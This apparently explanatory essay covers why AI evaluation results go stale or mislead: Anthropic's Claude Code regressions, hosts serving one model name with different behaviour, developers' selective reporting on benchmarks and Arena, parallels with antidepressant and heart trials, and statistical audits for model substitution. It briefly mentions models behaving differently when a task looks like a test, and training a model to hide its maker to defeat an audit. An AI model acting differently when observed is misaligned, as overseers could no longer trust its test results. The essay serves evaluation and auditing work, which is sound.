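Anthropic said that its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and that it had relied too heavily on noisy tests. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Users' complaints helped the company find the faults. It promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service, which makes sense because a separate test system might not have the routing error.

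### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

In a later case at Anthropic, users had been complaining since early March 2026 that Claude was getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to two deliberate changes and a bug, none of which altered a model's weights.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort but much shorter waits. Anthropic explained the change inside the program and let users switch back, but most kept the new default. After users complained, it restored high effort as the default on 7 April. Between those dates, a coding score obtained at high effort didn't reflect the setting most users had.

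On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour away. A bug repeated the deletion at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests missed the bug, which Anthropic fixed on 10 April.

The third change, on 16 April, added an instruction to the system prompt for Claude to keep the text between tool uses to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and found no harm. When users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The worst of several results tends to exaggerate a decline, but this drop appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance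 a less likely explanation. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

All three changes were in Anthropic's products and did not affect the interface that lets programmers call the models directly. An evaluator using that interface could have correctly reported no change in Opus 4.6 during the same weeks that Claude Code users correctly reported a decline.

### The same model at different hosts

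When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can run the model and sell access to it. Their services may differ greatly from the start, even if no one updates anything. Epoch AI compared hosts of GLM-4.6, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. In results for 15 hosts that The Decoder reproduced, the model scored around 80% at Together and Fireworks but under 40% at Mancer and AtlasCloud.

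Faults at those hosts could explain the weaker results even if the model knew just as much science. Epoch AI found hosts that returned empty or shortened answers, limited the number of requests, allowed less text than they advertised or passed on settings incorrectly. If a host returned nothing usable for half the questions, a score of 80% would fall to 40%. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* calls faults and instability at hosts the biggest source of evaluation errors. These problems affect new models most, which is also when people most want test results.

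Hosts can differ in more ways on more demanding tasks. *IBIB* (2026), a proposed testing method whose corresponding author works at the software company Iterate.ai, includes tasks that may need thirteen images in one request, a choice among 25 tools and an answer of more than 32,768 tokens. If a host accepts only ten images, a test that doesn't check for this limit will wrongly count the failure against the model. *IBIB* found no documented case of a published benchmark making this mistake, but says that proving one would require records that leaderboards don't keep.

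Hosts also make deliberate choices that affect safety results. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to GPT-5 models by default, according to Abraham and Bucknall, while OpenAI's service does not. The rate of harmful answers measured on one service would be a poor guide to the rate on the other. Hosts can also run the same model at different numerical precisions. Together states that it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed format called MXFP4, while Groq serves the same weights without disclosing the precision.

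Systems offered under the same model name can behave very differently. *The name is not the model*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a June 2026 experiment with 100 harmful requests to gemini-3.1-pro-preview. Each request went directly to Google and, at the same time, through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to various hosts. The system prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible. Eleven AI graders judged the answers, and by their median count the model complied with 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google.

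The author then used OpenRouter to compare two routes that both reported the same dated version of the model. One complied with about 27% of the requests and the other with only a few percent. Switching off the customer-controlled filters on Google's direct service made no real difference, so the gap may instead come from different weights, a hidden prompt or some other setting. The author does not claim to know which. The experiment covers one model name and one forwarding service, so it shows that a large gap can occur but not how often.

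### Ordinary randomness

Some differences between runs are due to chance alone, because most services choose each token partly at random. *The name is not the model* repeated the OpenRouter test three days later and again counted 57 acceptances, but 36 of the 100 decisions had changed, 18 from acceptance to refusal and 18 from refusal to acceptance. Someone who had checked only one of those 36 requests might have concluded that Google had updated the model.

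Turning off random sampling doesn't always make a model's answers repeatable. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can depend on how many requests a server processes together. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the answer can change too. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports identical tokens at every batch size tested when using 32-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than 16-bit. However, the batches contained 4 to 16 requests, and busy commercial services handle larger ones.

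Repeating a test several times within an hour shows roughly how much its results vary by chance. Later results well outside that range suggest a deliberate update or a fault, though an intermittent fault like Anthropic's can look much like chance variation. Statistical tests can help outsiders detect such changes, but they don't identify the cause.

In the Gemini experiment, the number of acceptances through OpenRouter fell from 57 to 19 in twelve days, although the dated version name stayed the same. The drop is too large to be explained by random sampling. But the counts included only answers with an explicit acceptance tag. On Google's direct service, where most answers lacked the tag, counting tags found about half as many harmful answers as the graders did. If OpenRouter's answers also began to arrive without tags, part of the drop was due to a change in format.

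A similar problem affected the study that first made many people aware of version drift. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The share of programming answers that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%, and many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Critics pointed out that the June version had begun putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the answers from running even when the code was correct.

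The objection is right about GPT-4's ability, since a person could delete the marks. But if a company's software ran GPT-4's answers automatically, it would have broken in June. The study was therefore good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour had changed and that old results needed checking, though not that the model had become worse at programming.

### An audit of 13 providers

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined whether the public can connect safety results with the services people use. It reviewed the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosts. None of the 13 met the paper's full standard for a chain of custody.

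To meet the standard, a provider must identify the exact version it evaluated, state in its API responses which version is now answering, and explain which changes in behaviour lead it to retest or to narrow its earlier safety claims. Without that explanation, a reader could match a result to a model but would not know whether the provider still stood by the result after changing a filter. The audit covered public documents, so some providers may have adequate private records.

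The researchers also ran four small tests, or probes, on live services. In one, they looked at answers that steer a risky conversation somewhere safer without refusing. An evaluator who only counted refusals would score such an answer as unsafe, or miss a change between refusing and redirecting.

The second probe found that behaviour varied between services offering DeepSeek V3. The third found that it varied between languages within a single service. A model can be more cautious in English than in another language without any change to the system, so an English-only safety result may not hold for people using other languages. In the fourth, the researchers tested whether behaviour changed over 30 days by sending repeated prompts with settings meant to remove randomness.

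Across the four probes, behaviour varied with the type of response, the service, the language and the date. The researchers say they cannot cleanly attribute these differences to a cause, because no public record ties the services to a specific evaluated version. For example, if two hosts answer the same question differently under the name DeepSeek V3, one might be running the December 2024 model and the other the March 2025 update, or both might be running identical weights with different filters, prompts or precision. Any of these differences could produce the same answers, and an outsider sees only the answers.

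The same uncertainty limits what the probes can prove about the published evaluations. The probes show that behaviour varies, but the system the developer tested could have varied in the same way. To establish that a published result is out of date, the researchers would need to compare against the tested version, which the providers' public documents don't identify.

### Why providers don't wait

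Freezing a service after its safety tests would keep the results valid, but it would also preserve every fault the tests missed. When OpenAI saw the problem with GPT-4o, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI was surely right to change the system prompt on Sunday night without waiting to repeat every test. Providers have the same reason to hurry when someone finds a new way around a safety filter. They also have commercial reasons, such as cutting costs, shortening waits and keeping up with competitors.

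A quick repair also changes the system, and Anthropic's attempt to fix its precision problem made things worse for some users. Going back to an earlier version is usually safer because the provider already has test results and experience with it, but this works only if the earlier version didn't have the problem. A provider that discovers a long-standing weakness has to deploy something new.

Good results before an update also give limited assurance about the updated model. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* shows, through theory and experiments, that tests of a model's visible answers can't reliably establish whether it will stay aligned (keep behaving as its developers intend) once someone updates it. A provider therefore has to test the updated model, even if the old one passed every test.

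Retesting becomes even harder if a model learns continually from its users. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, discusses this possibility. Developers now generally train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then release it. A model that kept learning after release would have no frozen version for the results to apply to, and it could change before the evaluators finished their report.

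## How are omitted results found, and how can omission be prevented?

In theory, a developer should gain very little by hiding a bad result. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that sensible buyers will assume the worst of a seller who keeps quiet about quality, so nearly every seller will choose to disclose it.

### Why silence should be bad news

Suppose many developers have run the same safety test, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. A reader who finds no score in a system card might first assume an average score of 50. Every developer that scored above 50 then has a reason to publish. Once they publish, the reader can infer that the remaining developers scored 50 or less, with an average of about 25, so those that scored between 25 and 50 have a reason to publish too. The same reasoning applies as the average falls to 12.5 and below, until only a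 developer that scored zero has nothing to gain from publishing.

This works only if publishing costs nothing and nobody can publish a false score. Readers also have to agree on which scores are good, notice when one is missing, and think less of the developer for leaving it out. Most importantly, they have to know that the developer has a score it hasn't published.

To see how much depends on that last premise, suppose each developer has run the test with probability *q*, and readers know *q* but not who ran it. A silent developer may now simply have no result. Developers that scored below some cut-off *t* (written as a fraction of the top score) will stay silent. A developer exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way, so *t* must equal the score that readers expect from a silent developer:

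$$t=\frac{(1-q)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}+q\,t\cdot\tfrac{t}{2}}{(1-q)+q\,t}$$

The first term on top stands for developers that never ran the test, whose expected score is one half. The second stands for those that ran it and scored below *t*. Solving for *t* gives

$$t=\frac{\sqrt{1-q}}{1+\sqrt{1-q}}$$

If half of the developers ran the test, those that scored below 41 out of 100 withhold their scores. The cut-off falls to 24 if 90% ran it, and is still 9 if 99% did. When the cut-off is 24, readers treat every developer that published no score as if it had scored 24, which is generous to one that scored 3 and unfair to one that never ran the test.

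Readers of AI reports are worse off than this, because they seldom know *q*. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Strategic Evaluation* that developers often have the resources to build private benchmarks that never become public. Readers can't notice that a score is missing if they have never heard of the test. Best-of-N selection leaves no visible gap at all, because a developer who runs a test twenty times and publishes the best score has still reported a score for that test.

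Readers could find omitted results by comparing a report with a list of tests drawn up before anyone knew the results. Medicine has such lists, and researchers have used them to measure how much goes unreported.

### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

A drug company that wants approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, whatever the results. The FDA's reviews therefore cover trials that never appeared in a journal. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared these reviews with the published articles for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. The counts below come from a later review article, *Reporting bias in medical research*.

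| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have found 51 trials, 94% of them apparently positive. The full set had 74 trials, and the FDA considered only 51% of them positive. The published results also made the drugs' effect look 32% larger.

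Missing trials account for only part of the exaggeration. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that every trial of fluoxetine (Prozac) had published results, yet the drug's effect was still 10% smaller in the FDA's data. Some journal articles had reported their analyses selectively. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* describes how negative trials became positive in print. Some articles left out unfavourable outcomes. Others replaced the primary outcome, the measure meant to decide whether the trial succeeded, with a secondary one that had come out better. Readers could not have discovered these changes from the articles alone.

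The FDA's files are incomplete too. They don't cover trials done after approval. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* reports that the records the FDA released on request for six antidepressants lacked the average improvement for nine trials that had failed to show a benefit. It found data for four of those trials on a drug company's website.

Reporting later improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%, up from 11% for the older drugs). Published results overstated the drugs' effect by 0.05 on a standard scale, down from 0.10. New rules on registering trials and reporting their results, introduced in 2005 and 2007,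 may explain the improvement, but the newer trials were also few in number and about three times as large as the older ones.

Most of the remaining problem came from one drug, vilazodone. The FDA had seven trials of it, and journals had published the two positive ones but none of the five negative ones.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Turner's comparisons show that results went missing but don't show how much registration helps. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers registered all of the later trials, but none of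 the earlier ones, on ClinicalTrials.gov, the public US registry, before publishing.

Registration makes researchers name their primary outcome before they publish, so they can't pick the best-looking one afterwards. Good evidence that this mattered comes from the 25 later trials, 12 of which found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to present those as their main results, about half of the later trials might have looked successful, a similar share to the earlier trials.

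Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the drop in positive results. Newer trials might have compared drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, which would make a benefit harder to show, but the share using placebos hardly changed (60% before and 64% after). Industry helped fund or supplied drugs for 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have produced more positive results. Better trial management would reduce random error and make real benefits easier to detect. Unpublished failures are an unlikely cause because nearly all trials of this size are published, and leaving out failures would, if anything, have made the published record look better.

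Weaker treatments are harder to rule out as an explanation. Approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, and eight of the later trials tested hormones, vitamins or omega-3 fats. Deaths offer a partial check, since researchers have less freedom in how they count them. Five of the earlier trials found a significant reduction in deaths, compared with at most one of the later trials. This is consistent with weaker treatments, but the numbers are too small to support a conclusion.

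Kaplan and Irvin list 18 of the 25 later trials as starting before 2000, so the researchers had registered those trials before publishing but not before starting. Registering at that stage could still have kept them from switching outcomes later, if they hadn't yet seen the results. Registration probably caused some of the fall from 57% to 8%, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much.

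### Finding omissions without a registry

AI has no equivalent of the FDA's files, so outsiders have to look for traces that an omission has left behind.

The easiest check is to compare the number of items or runs in a report with the number there should have been. A single run on 40 questions, each marked right or wrong, can only produce multiples of 2.5%, so a reported 71% means that the evaluators averaged several runs, gave partial credit or used a different number of questions. Medical journals make this check easier with a diagram that accounts for every patient at each stage. 14 of Kaplan and Irvin's 25 later trials included one, compared with 5 of the 30 earlier ones. Counting can prove that items are missing and show the most they could have changed the score, as it did for the 23 coding problems OpenAI left out for GPT-5. It can't show why they are missing or reveal a second complete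 run that nobody mentioned.

Archived copies of web pages can prove that a developer once published a different number. The changes to GPT-6 Astra's launch table came to light this way. An archive can't recover a score that the developer never posted, and it doesn't show why a number changed. It may also miss a version that was online for only an hour.

Researchers can estimate how many private variants a developer is testing on a public platform by asking the anonymous models who made them, as Singh and colleagues did for Meta's variants on Chatbot Arena. This method doesn't reveal the variants' scores, and a developer could easily prevent it from working by training its models not to identify their maker.

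Independent reruns are better at revealing selective reporting when they cover many tests. Suppose a developer ran each of its tests ten times and published the best score. A fresh run would score about 1.5 standard errors lower on average, but both scores are noisy, so a single shortfall of that size proves little. If an outsider reran 20 different tests, and their errors were independent, the average shortfall would be nearly six times its own standard error. Chance could not plausibly explain that, but a weaker harness or a change in the model could, so the outsider would need to use the same snapshot and settings before attributing the shortfall to selection.

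Insiders may know about tests that left no public trace, and only they are likely to have evidence of motive. But they may know only part of the story or have a grievance, and both may have been true of Yann LeCun when he said Llama 4 results were fudged. A dated message or test log from inside the company would be much better evidence than anyone's recollection.

Statisticians can also check whether a set of results is too good to be true. Suppose a launch table has twelve comparisons with a competitor and the new model wins them all. If it had a 70% chance of winning each one, independently of the others, it would win all twelve only 1.4% of the time, so the developer may have left out some losses. But the 70% is a guess, and a model that does well on one coding test will probably do well on the next, which makes twelve wins less surprising than the calculation suggests.

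Statistical checks for missing trials can fail badly, as they did for the antidepressant trials. Results vary more among small trials than large ones, so if researchers withhold the disappointing small trials, a plot of results against trial size (a funnel plot) should look lopsided. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the plots of published data showed no such pattern for any of the 12 drugs, although 23 of the 74 trials were missing. A normal-looking plot is therefore little reassurance that no trials are missing, though a lopsided one is still a reason to ask questions.

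### Registering a test plan

A developer could file a plan before running its evaluations. The plan would list the tests, harness, settings, scoring rule and number of runs, as well as how the developer will choose the snapshot and which faults justify discarding a run. It would also identify which result is the main one and, for a safety test, the score that counts as a failure. An outside body would keep the dated plan and compare it with the eventual system card. The comparison is essential because filing alone does not correct what is published. The FDA's files on drug trials existed for years while doctors relied on the journals.

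Preregistration is easier to cheat in AI than in medicine. A heart trial takes years and involves hundreds or thousands of patients, so a company can hardly run one in secret before registering it. But an AI developer can run many benchmarks in an afternoon, then file a plan to run only the ones that went well. To prevent this, an outside evaluator could withhold the questions until the developer has filed its plan.

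The evaluator could also choose the tests. Truong and colleagues prove that when an evaluator publishes a fixed list of tests that doesn't cover everything that matters, the evaluator can't count on developers to do well on what the list leaves out. If the evaluator instead draws a test at random from a larger private collection, a developer has reason to prepare for anything it thinks might come up. Truong and colleagues model what developers train for, but the same arrangement would stop a developer from choosing which results to report, provided the evaluator published every score.

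When tests are selected at random, a single test gives a noisy score, but drawing more tests reveals more of them to developers. In one model, the upper limit on society's loss from developers learning the tests is proportional to *m*/(*m* + *F*), where *m* is the number of tests drawn so far and *F* is the number of possible tests. With 1,000 possible tests and 20 drawn each week, the limit reaches about half of its maximum after a year. The evaluator has to keep adding new kinds of test to keep it low.

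### Logging every run

If readers had a log of every run, including crashed and abandoned ones, they could correct for selection themselves. For example, if twelve variants were equally good and only the best score was reported, a reader could subtract about 1.6 standard errors from it to remove the expected boost from luck.

A log kept by the developer contains only the runs that the developer chose to enter. An organisation that runs the tests or holds the questions can instead count the attempts itself and publish the number beside the score. It can also refuse to let a developer withdraw a result after seeing it. Public leaderboards are well placed to do both.

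### What Arena changed after 2025

LMArena (now Arena) has rewritten its rules since the disputes over Llama 4 and private testing. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it introduced a "preliminary" label on 18 September 2025 for every model that a provider tests anonymously and then releases. This label covers more models than the one LMArena had promised in its reply to Singh and colleagues, because the new label has no threshold of ten variants. But the rule requires only "enough" fresh votes, not the promised 2,000.

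Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, limit the leaderboard to models the public can use, with an exception for early releases on Arena itself. To use the exception, a provider must announce the early access publicly and make the model generally available within two weeks. It must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and give Arena access for at least 30 days. If the two models differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the released one. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the version dated 30 April, already had these conditions, while LMArena's policy of September 2025 did not. The conditions are a sensible response to the Llama 4 affair, though the written confirmation still relies on the provider's honesty.

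Arena also changed how it chooses models for battles. In September 2025, public models with higher scores were more likely to be chosen. Now every public model typically has the same chance, with some adjustments.

The rules on private variants have changed much less. Providers may still test several variants of an unreleased model, receive the results privately, choose among the variants and withdraw any of them at any time. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a model tested under a codename joins the public leaderboard only if it meets both the company's criteria for release and Arena's requirements. Providers can't withdraw a model that is already public once Arena has started testing it, and Arena will publish its score.

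The policy does not require anyone to publish how many variants a provider tried. Arena may consider a rating stable after as few as 1,000 votes, when its standard error is about 11 points by Singh and colleagues' formula. The best of ten equally good variants would start about 17 points too high by luck alone. Arena can discard those early votes. On 12 July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, although it gave no reason in the changelog.

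Arena defends private testing by arguing that companies try many variations privately anyway, and that testing them on Arena gives the public a say. This is a fair point, and a ban might just move the selection somewhere outsiders can't see it. The limit of three variants that Singh and colleagues proposed carries some of the same risk. Publishing the number of variants seems a better first step, since readers could then judge how much to discount a score, and companies could still test as many as they like. But Arena sells evaluations to AI companies, among others, so it has a commercial reason to keep private testing attractive to them.

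Arena has been more forthcoming about changes to its own methods. On 12 October 2026 it replaced a measure of how quickly AI agents recover from command-line errors, because the old measure gave no credit to agents that made no errors. Arena explained the problem in its changelog and warned that many models' scores had shifted.

### Letting evaluators publish

An outside evaluator can't reliably fill a gap in a developer's report if the developer has to approve what the evaluator publishes, as OpenAI did with METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The FDA's reviews exposed the missing antidepressant trials because the drug companies didn't decide what the reviews included.

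A contract signed before testing begins could give the evaluator the right to publish after a fixed period. The developer could ask the evaluator to remove only certain kinds of material, such as trade secrets or instructions for an attack, and the published report would mark every removal. If the developer cancelled the evaluation partway through, the evaluator could disclose that too.

Even a good contract wouldn't make the evaluator fully independent. Experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues pointed out that companies give outside auditors access to their models voluntarily. A company may not invite back an evaluator that publishes an unwelcome result.

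### Reporting templates

A reporting template lists what every report should contain, which makes gaps easier to spot. STREAM does this for chemical and biological tests. The "audit card" proposed by Staufer and colleagues focuses more on the circumstances of an evaluation, including who the evaluators were, who chose and paid them, and what access they had.

Staufer and colleagues checked 20 reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025, against the nine parts of their template. They scored each part 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a thorough one, and the average was 0.86. The part on limitations had the highest average, 1.30, and the part on the integrity of the process had the lowest, 0.15. Only 3 of the 20 reports gave any details of how the evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those details tended to be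 about the people hired for human comparison tests, not the main evaluators. Seven specified what access, computing power or time the evaluators had. None stated what would make its results out of date, such as further training.

Thoroughness varied even within one company, with Google's four reports scoring between 0.56 and 1.44. The scores measure only disclosure, so a developer could get full marks for the part on outside review by stating that there was none and explaining why. A completed audit card might also not show best-of-N selection, because the template refers evaluators to other guidance for the technical details of their tests.

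Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, come closer to addressing selection. They propose TRACE, an audit that examines whether a model behaves differently when a task looks like a test. The report must include at least the model's version, the date of access, the settings, the query budget and any excluded cases. The query budget is particularly useful because if evaluators had a budget of 10,000 requests and reported 500 answers, a reader would know to ask about the rest. The auditor must also set the threshold for a safety claim in advance and report what fraction of the original test the audit repeated.

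If the auditor can't measure the difference between behaviour in tests and in ordinary use, TRACE treats the safety claim as weakened until someone can. This turns Grossman and Milgrom's advice about silence into a rule. The rule applies even if a reader doesn't notice that evidence is missing, and it gives developers a reason to supply it.

Neither template guarantees that the entries are true. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge this and note that other fields rely on formal scrutiny and occasional legal action to deal with fraud. A specific false statement is still easier to challenge than a vague omission, because a single log file can be enough to disprove a claim like "no cases excluded".

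### Cost, secrecy and exploratory testing

More reporting takes time, and evaluators often have little to spare. Staufer and colleagues worry that the extra work could reduce the quality of evaluations, especially at small organisations. But the details that matter most for selection take little effort to report. Software can count runs and exclusions automatically, and a developer already knows how many variants it submitted to a leaderboard. Full registration could be reserved for tests that support a release decision or a headline claim.

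Developers may also object that a public test plan would reveal their unreleased models and research priorities. Plans for some safety tests would be dangerous to publish in full. An outside body could keep the plan sealed until the model's release, then publish it with the dangerous parts removed. Readers could then still check whether the developer had changed its main measure or dropped a test. There seems to be less reason to keep the number of runs secret after release, since the developer is already advertising the best run's result.

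The hardest objection to requiring preregistration concerns exploratory testing. Evaluators looking for unexpected behaviour follow up whatever seems odd, and they can't preregister tests they haven't yet thought of. Anthropic's search for bad behaviour in Claude Opus 4 was largely exploratory. A rule that allowed only preregistered tests would make such searches impossible and leave models less safe.

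Under preregistration, the later heart trials could still report benefits on secondary outcomes, but they couldn't present them as the main result. An AI developer could likewise report exploratory findings, label them clearly, and confirm any important one with a new, registered test.

If developers had to publish every exploratory result in a system card, they might look less hard for disturbing ones. It would be better to require developers to run a minimum set of registered tests and publish the results, and to let an independent reviewer read the exploratory logs in confidence. Developers would then have less reason to avoid looking for problems, and someone outside the company would know what they had found.

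## How can outsiders tell that the model behind a name has changed?

Outsiders can send the same requests to a service at two different times and check whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain. They can't inspect a hosted model's weights or system prompt, so they have to rely on its outputs. The available methods differ mainly in cost and in how small a change they can detect.

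### Repeating a benchmark

The simplest method is to run a benchmark now, run it again next month and compare the scores. Both scores contain chance errors, so a small drop proves little. The auditor first has to decide how small a drop matters, how often a false alarm is acceptable (the significance level), and how likely the test should be to catch a real drop of that size (its power). To detect a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of independent questions needed on each occasion is roughly

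$$n \approx \frac{(z_{\text{level}}+z_{\text{power}})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The two *z* values come from the bell curve. They are 1.96 for a 5% significance level and 0.84 for 80% power. For a fall from 80% to 75%, this gives

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times (0.16+0.1875)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

An auditor who asks 1,090 questions each time will still miss one in five real drops of this size. Smaller drops take far more questions to detect, such as about 6,500 each time for a fall from 80% to 78%.

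Asking the same questions in both tests makes a change easier to detect, because differences in question difficulty cancel out. If 10% of the answers go from right to wrong and 5% go from wrong to right, about 470 questions are enough to detect the drop in accuracy.

Even so, the cost of repeated testing adds up. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) mentions DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day. Its creator stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A company could easily afford that for the one model it depends on, but nobody was paying to monitor the hundreds of others.

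A total score can also hide a change. If a new version of a model misses ten questions that the old one got right, but correctly answers ten that the old one missed, the score stays the same. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, add that audits of this kind usually turn off random sampling and ask for short answers. These audits therefore check only the model's most likely answer on a narrow range of tasks, while many customers want long answers and leave sampling on.

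### Comparing two samples of text

Model equality testing compares the text of answers, so the auditor doesn't need to know which answers are right. The auditor collects one sample of answers from a reference and another from the service, using the same prompts and settings. The reference can be the same service at an earlier date or, if the developer has published the weights, a copy that the auditor runs.

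Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a random snippet of Wikipedia in one of five languages. They took an average of ten answers per prompt from each source and cut them off at 50 tokens. To measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are, they counted the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the samples is then

$$D = \text{similarity within A} + \text{similarity within B} - 2 \times \text{similarity between A and B}$$

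Suppose two answers from the old service match at 12 positions on average, as do two answers from the new one, but an old answer and a new answer match at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If nothing had changed, old and new answers would also match at about 12 positions, and the distance would be close to zero.

A permutation test shows whether a distance of 6 is larger than chance would produce. The auditor mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two new piles and calculates the distance again. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how large the distance tends to be when the piles don't differ systematically. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ.

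In simulations at the 5% significance level, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that the researchers had compressed or watermarked (altered so that software can later recognise their text). It seldom distinguished 32-bit from 16-bit weights, a difference most users would never notice. It detected fine-tuning (a further round of training) more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the model was trained on code and tested with prompts from Wikipedia.

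The researchers then tested 31 services from nine hosting companies in the summer of 2024, each offering one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. They ran the test at the stricter 1% level, repeated it ten times, and flagged a service only if at least half of the repeats showed a difference from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. They flagged 11 of the 31; chance alone would have produced fewer than one. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Every Perplexity service failed, and the company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Together AI's services all passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and that the company did not see the results before publication.

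*DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying what a host is running, describes a related test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. For each prompt, the auditor draws about 100 answers from a local copy of the model and ranks the service's answer among them. If the service is running the same model, the ranks will be spread evenly over many prompts. If they cluster at one end, the models differ. This test saves queries to the service, but the auditor must have the model's weights.

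### Auditing for a substituted model

A host has a financial reason to serve a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well outsiders could detect this substitution, focusing on compressed copies of the advertised model. Most methods that rely on output text alone did badly.

The researchers trained software to recognise each version's writing style from 10,000 of its answers. The software then identified the version correctly 49% to 52% of the time, no better than chance, although the same technique had been about 98% accurate at telling unrelated models apart. Asking the model what it was didn't help either. It usually gave its family name correctly but seldom its size or precision, and a one-line system prompt could often make it identify itself as another company's model.

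Compression hardly changed benchmark scores. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on MMLU at full precision and 77.84% when compressed to 8 bits. By the formula above, detecting a difference that small would take about 250,000 independent questions each time the model is tested, and MMLU has about 14,000. On GPQA Diamond, a harder science test, the compressed version scored higher than the full-precision version (33.2% versus 29.6%).

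Cai and colleagues also had less success with model equality testing than its inventors, Gao and colleagues, who reported good results against 8-bit compression. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the test detected 8-bit compression of the smaller models less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5% of the time, which is its false alarm rate. An auditor would be wise to check first that the test can detect a known change.

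The test can also fail a host that is serving the right model. Cai and colleagues note that different hosts' software can produce quite large distances between copies of the same model. Even with random sampling off, the answers they got from commercial services never exactly matched those from their own copies. Comparing a service's answers with its own earlier ones avoids most of this problem, since the host's software has usually stayed the same. But if the host updates that software, the test may raise an alarm even though the weights have not changed.

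The best evidence in the audit came from the probabilities behind the text, when the host revealed them.

### Tracking token probabilities

Some services return log probabilities, or logprobs, along with the answer. These are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens, and they contain much more information than the text. Suppose a model's most likely first token has a logprob of −0.70, which is a probability of 49.7%, and an update lowers it to −0.75, or 47.2%. To detect the difference reliably, an auditor who saw only the chosen tokens would need about 6,700 answers from before the update and another 6,700 from after it, while one who could see the logprobs might need only a few.

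The logprobs also fluctuate between identical requests, so the auditor can't simply check whether two values are equal. In their 2025 paper, Chauvin and colleagues sent a service the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, ten times on each occasion. They averaged each token's logprob for each occasion, took the absolute difference between the two averages, and averaged those differences over all the tokens:

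$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{\text{before}}-\bar a_i^{\text{after}}\right|$$

A permutation test then shows whether *S* is larger than chance would produce.

To compare the methods, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open models, some changed heavily and some barely at all. The detection score below is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen altered model a higher reading than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs are for sending each prompt once an hour for a year at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens.

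| Method | What the auditor compares | Detection score (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
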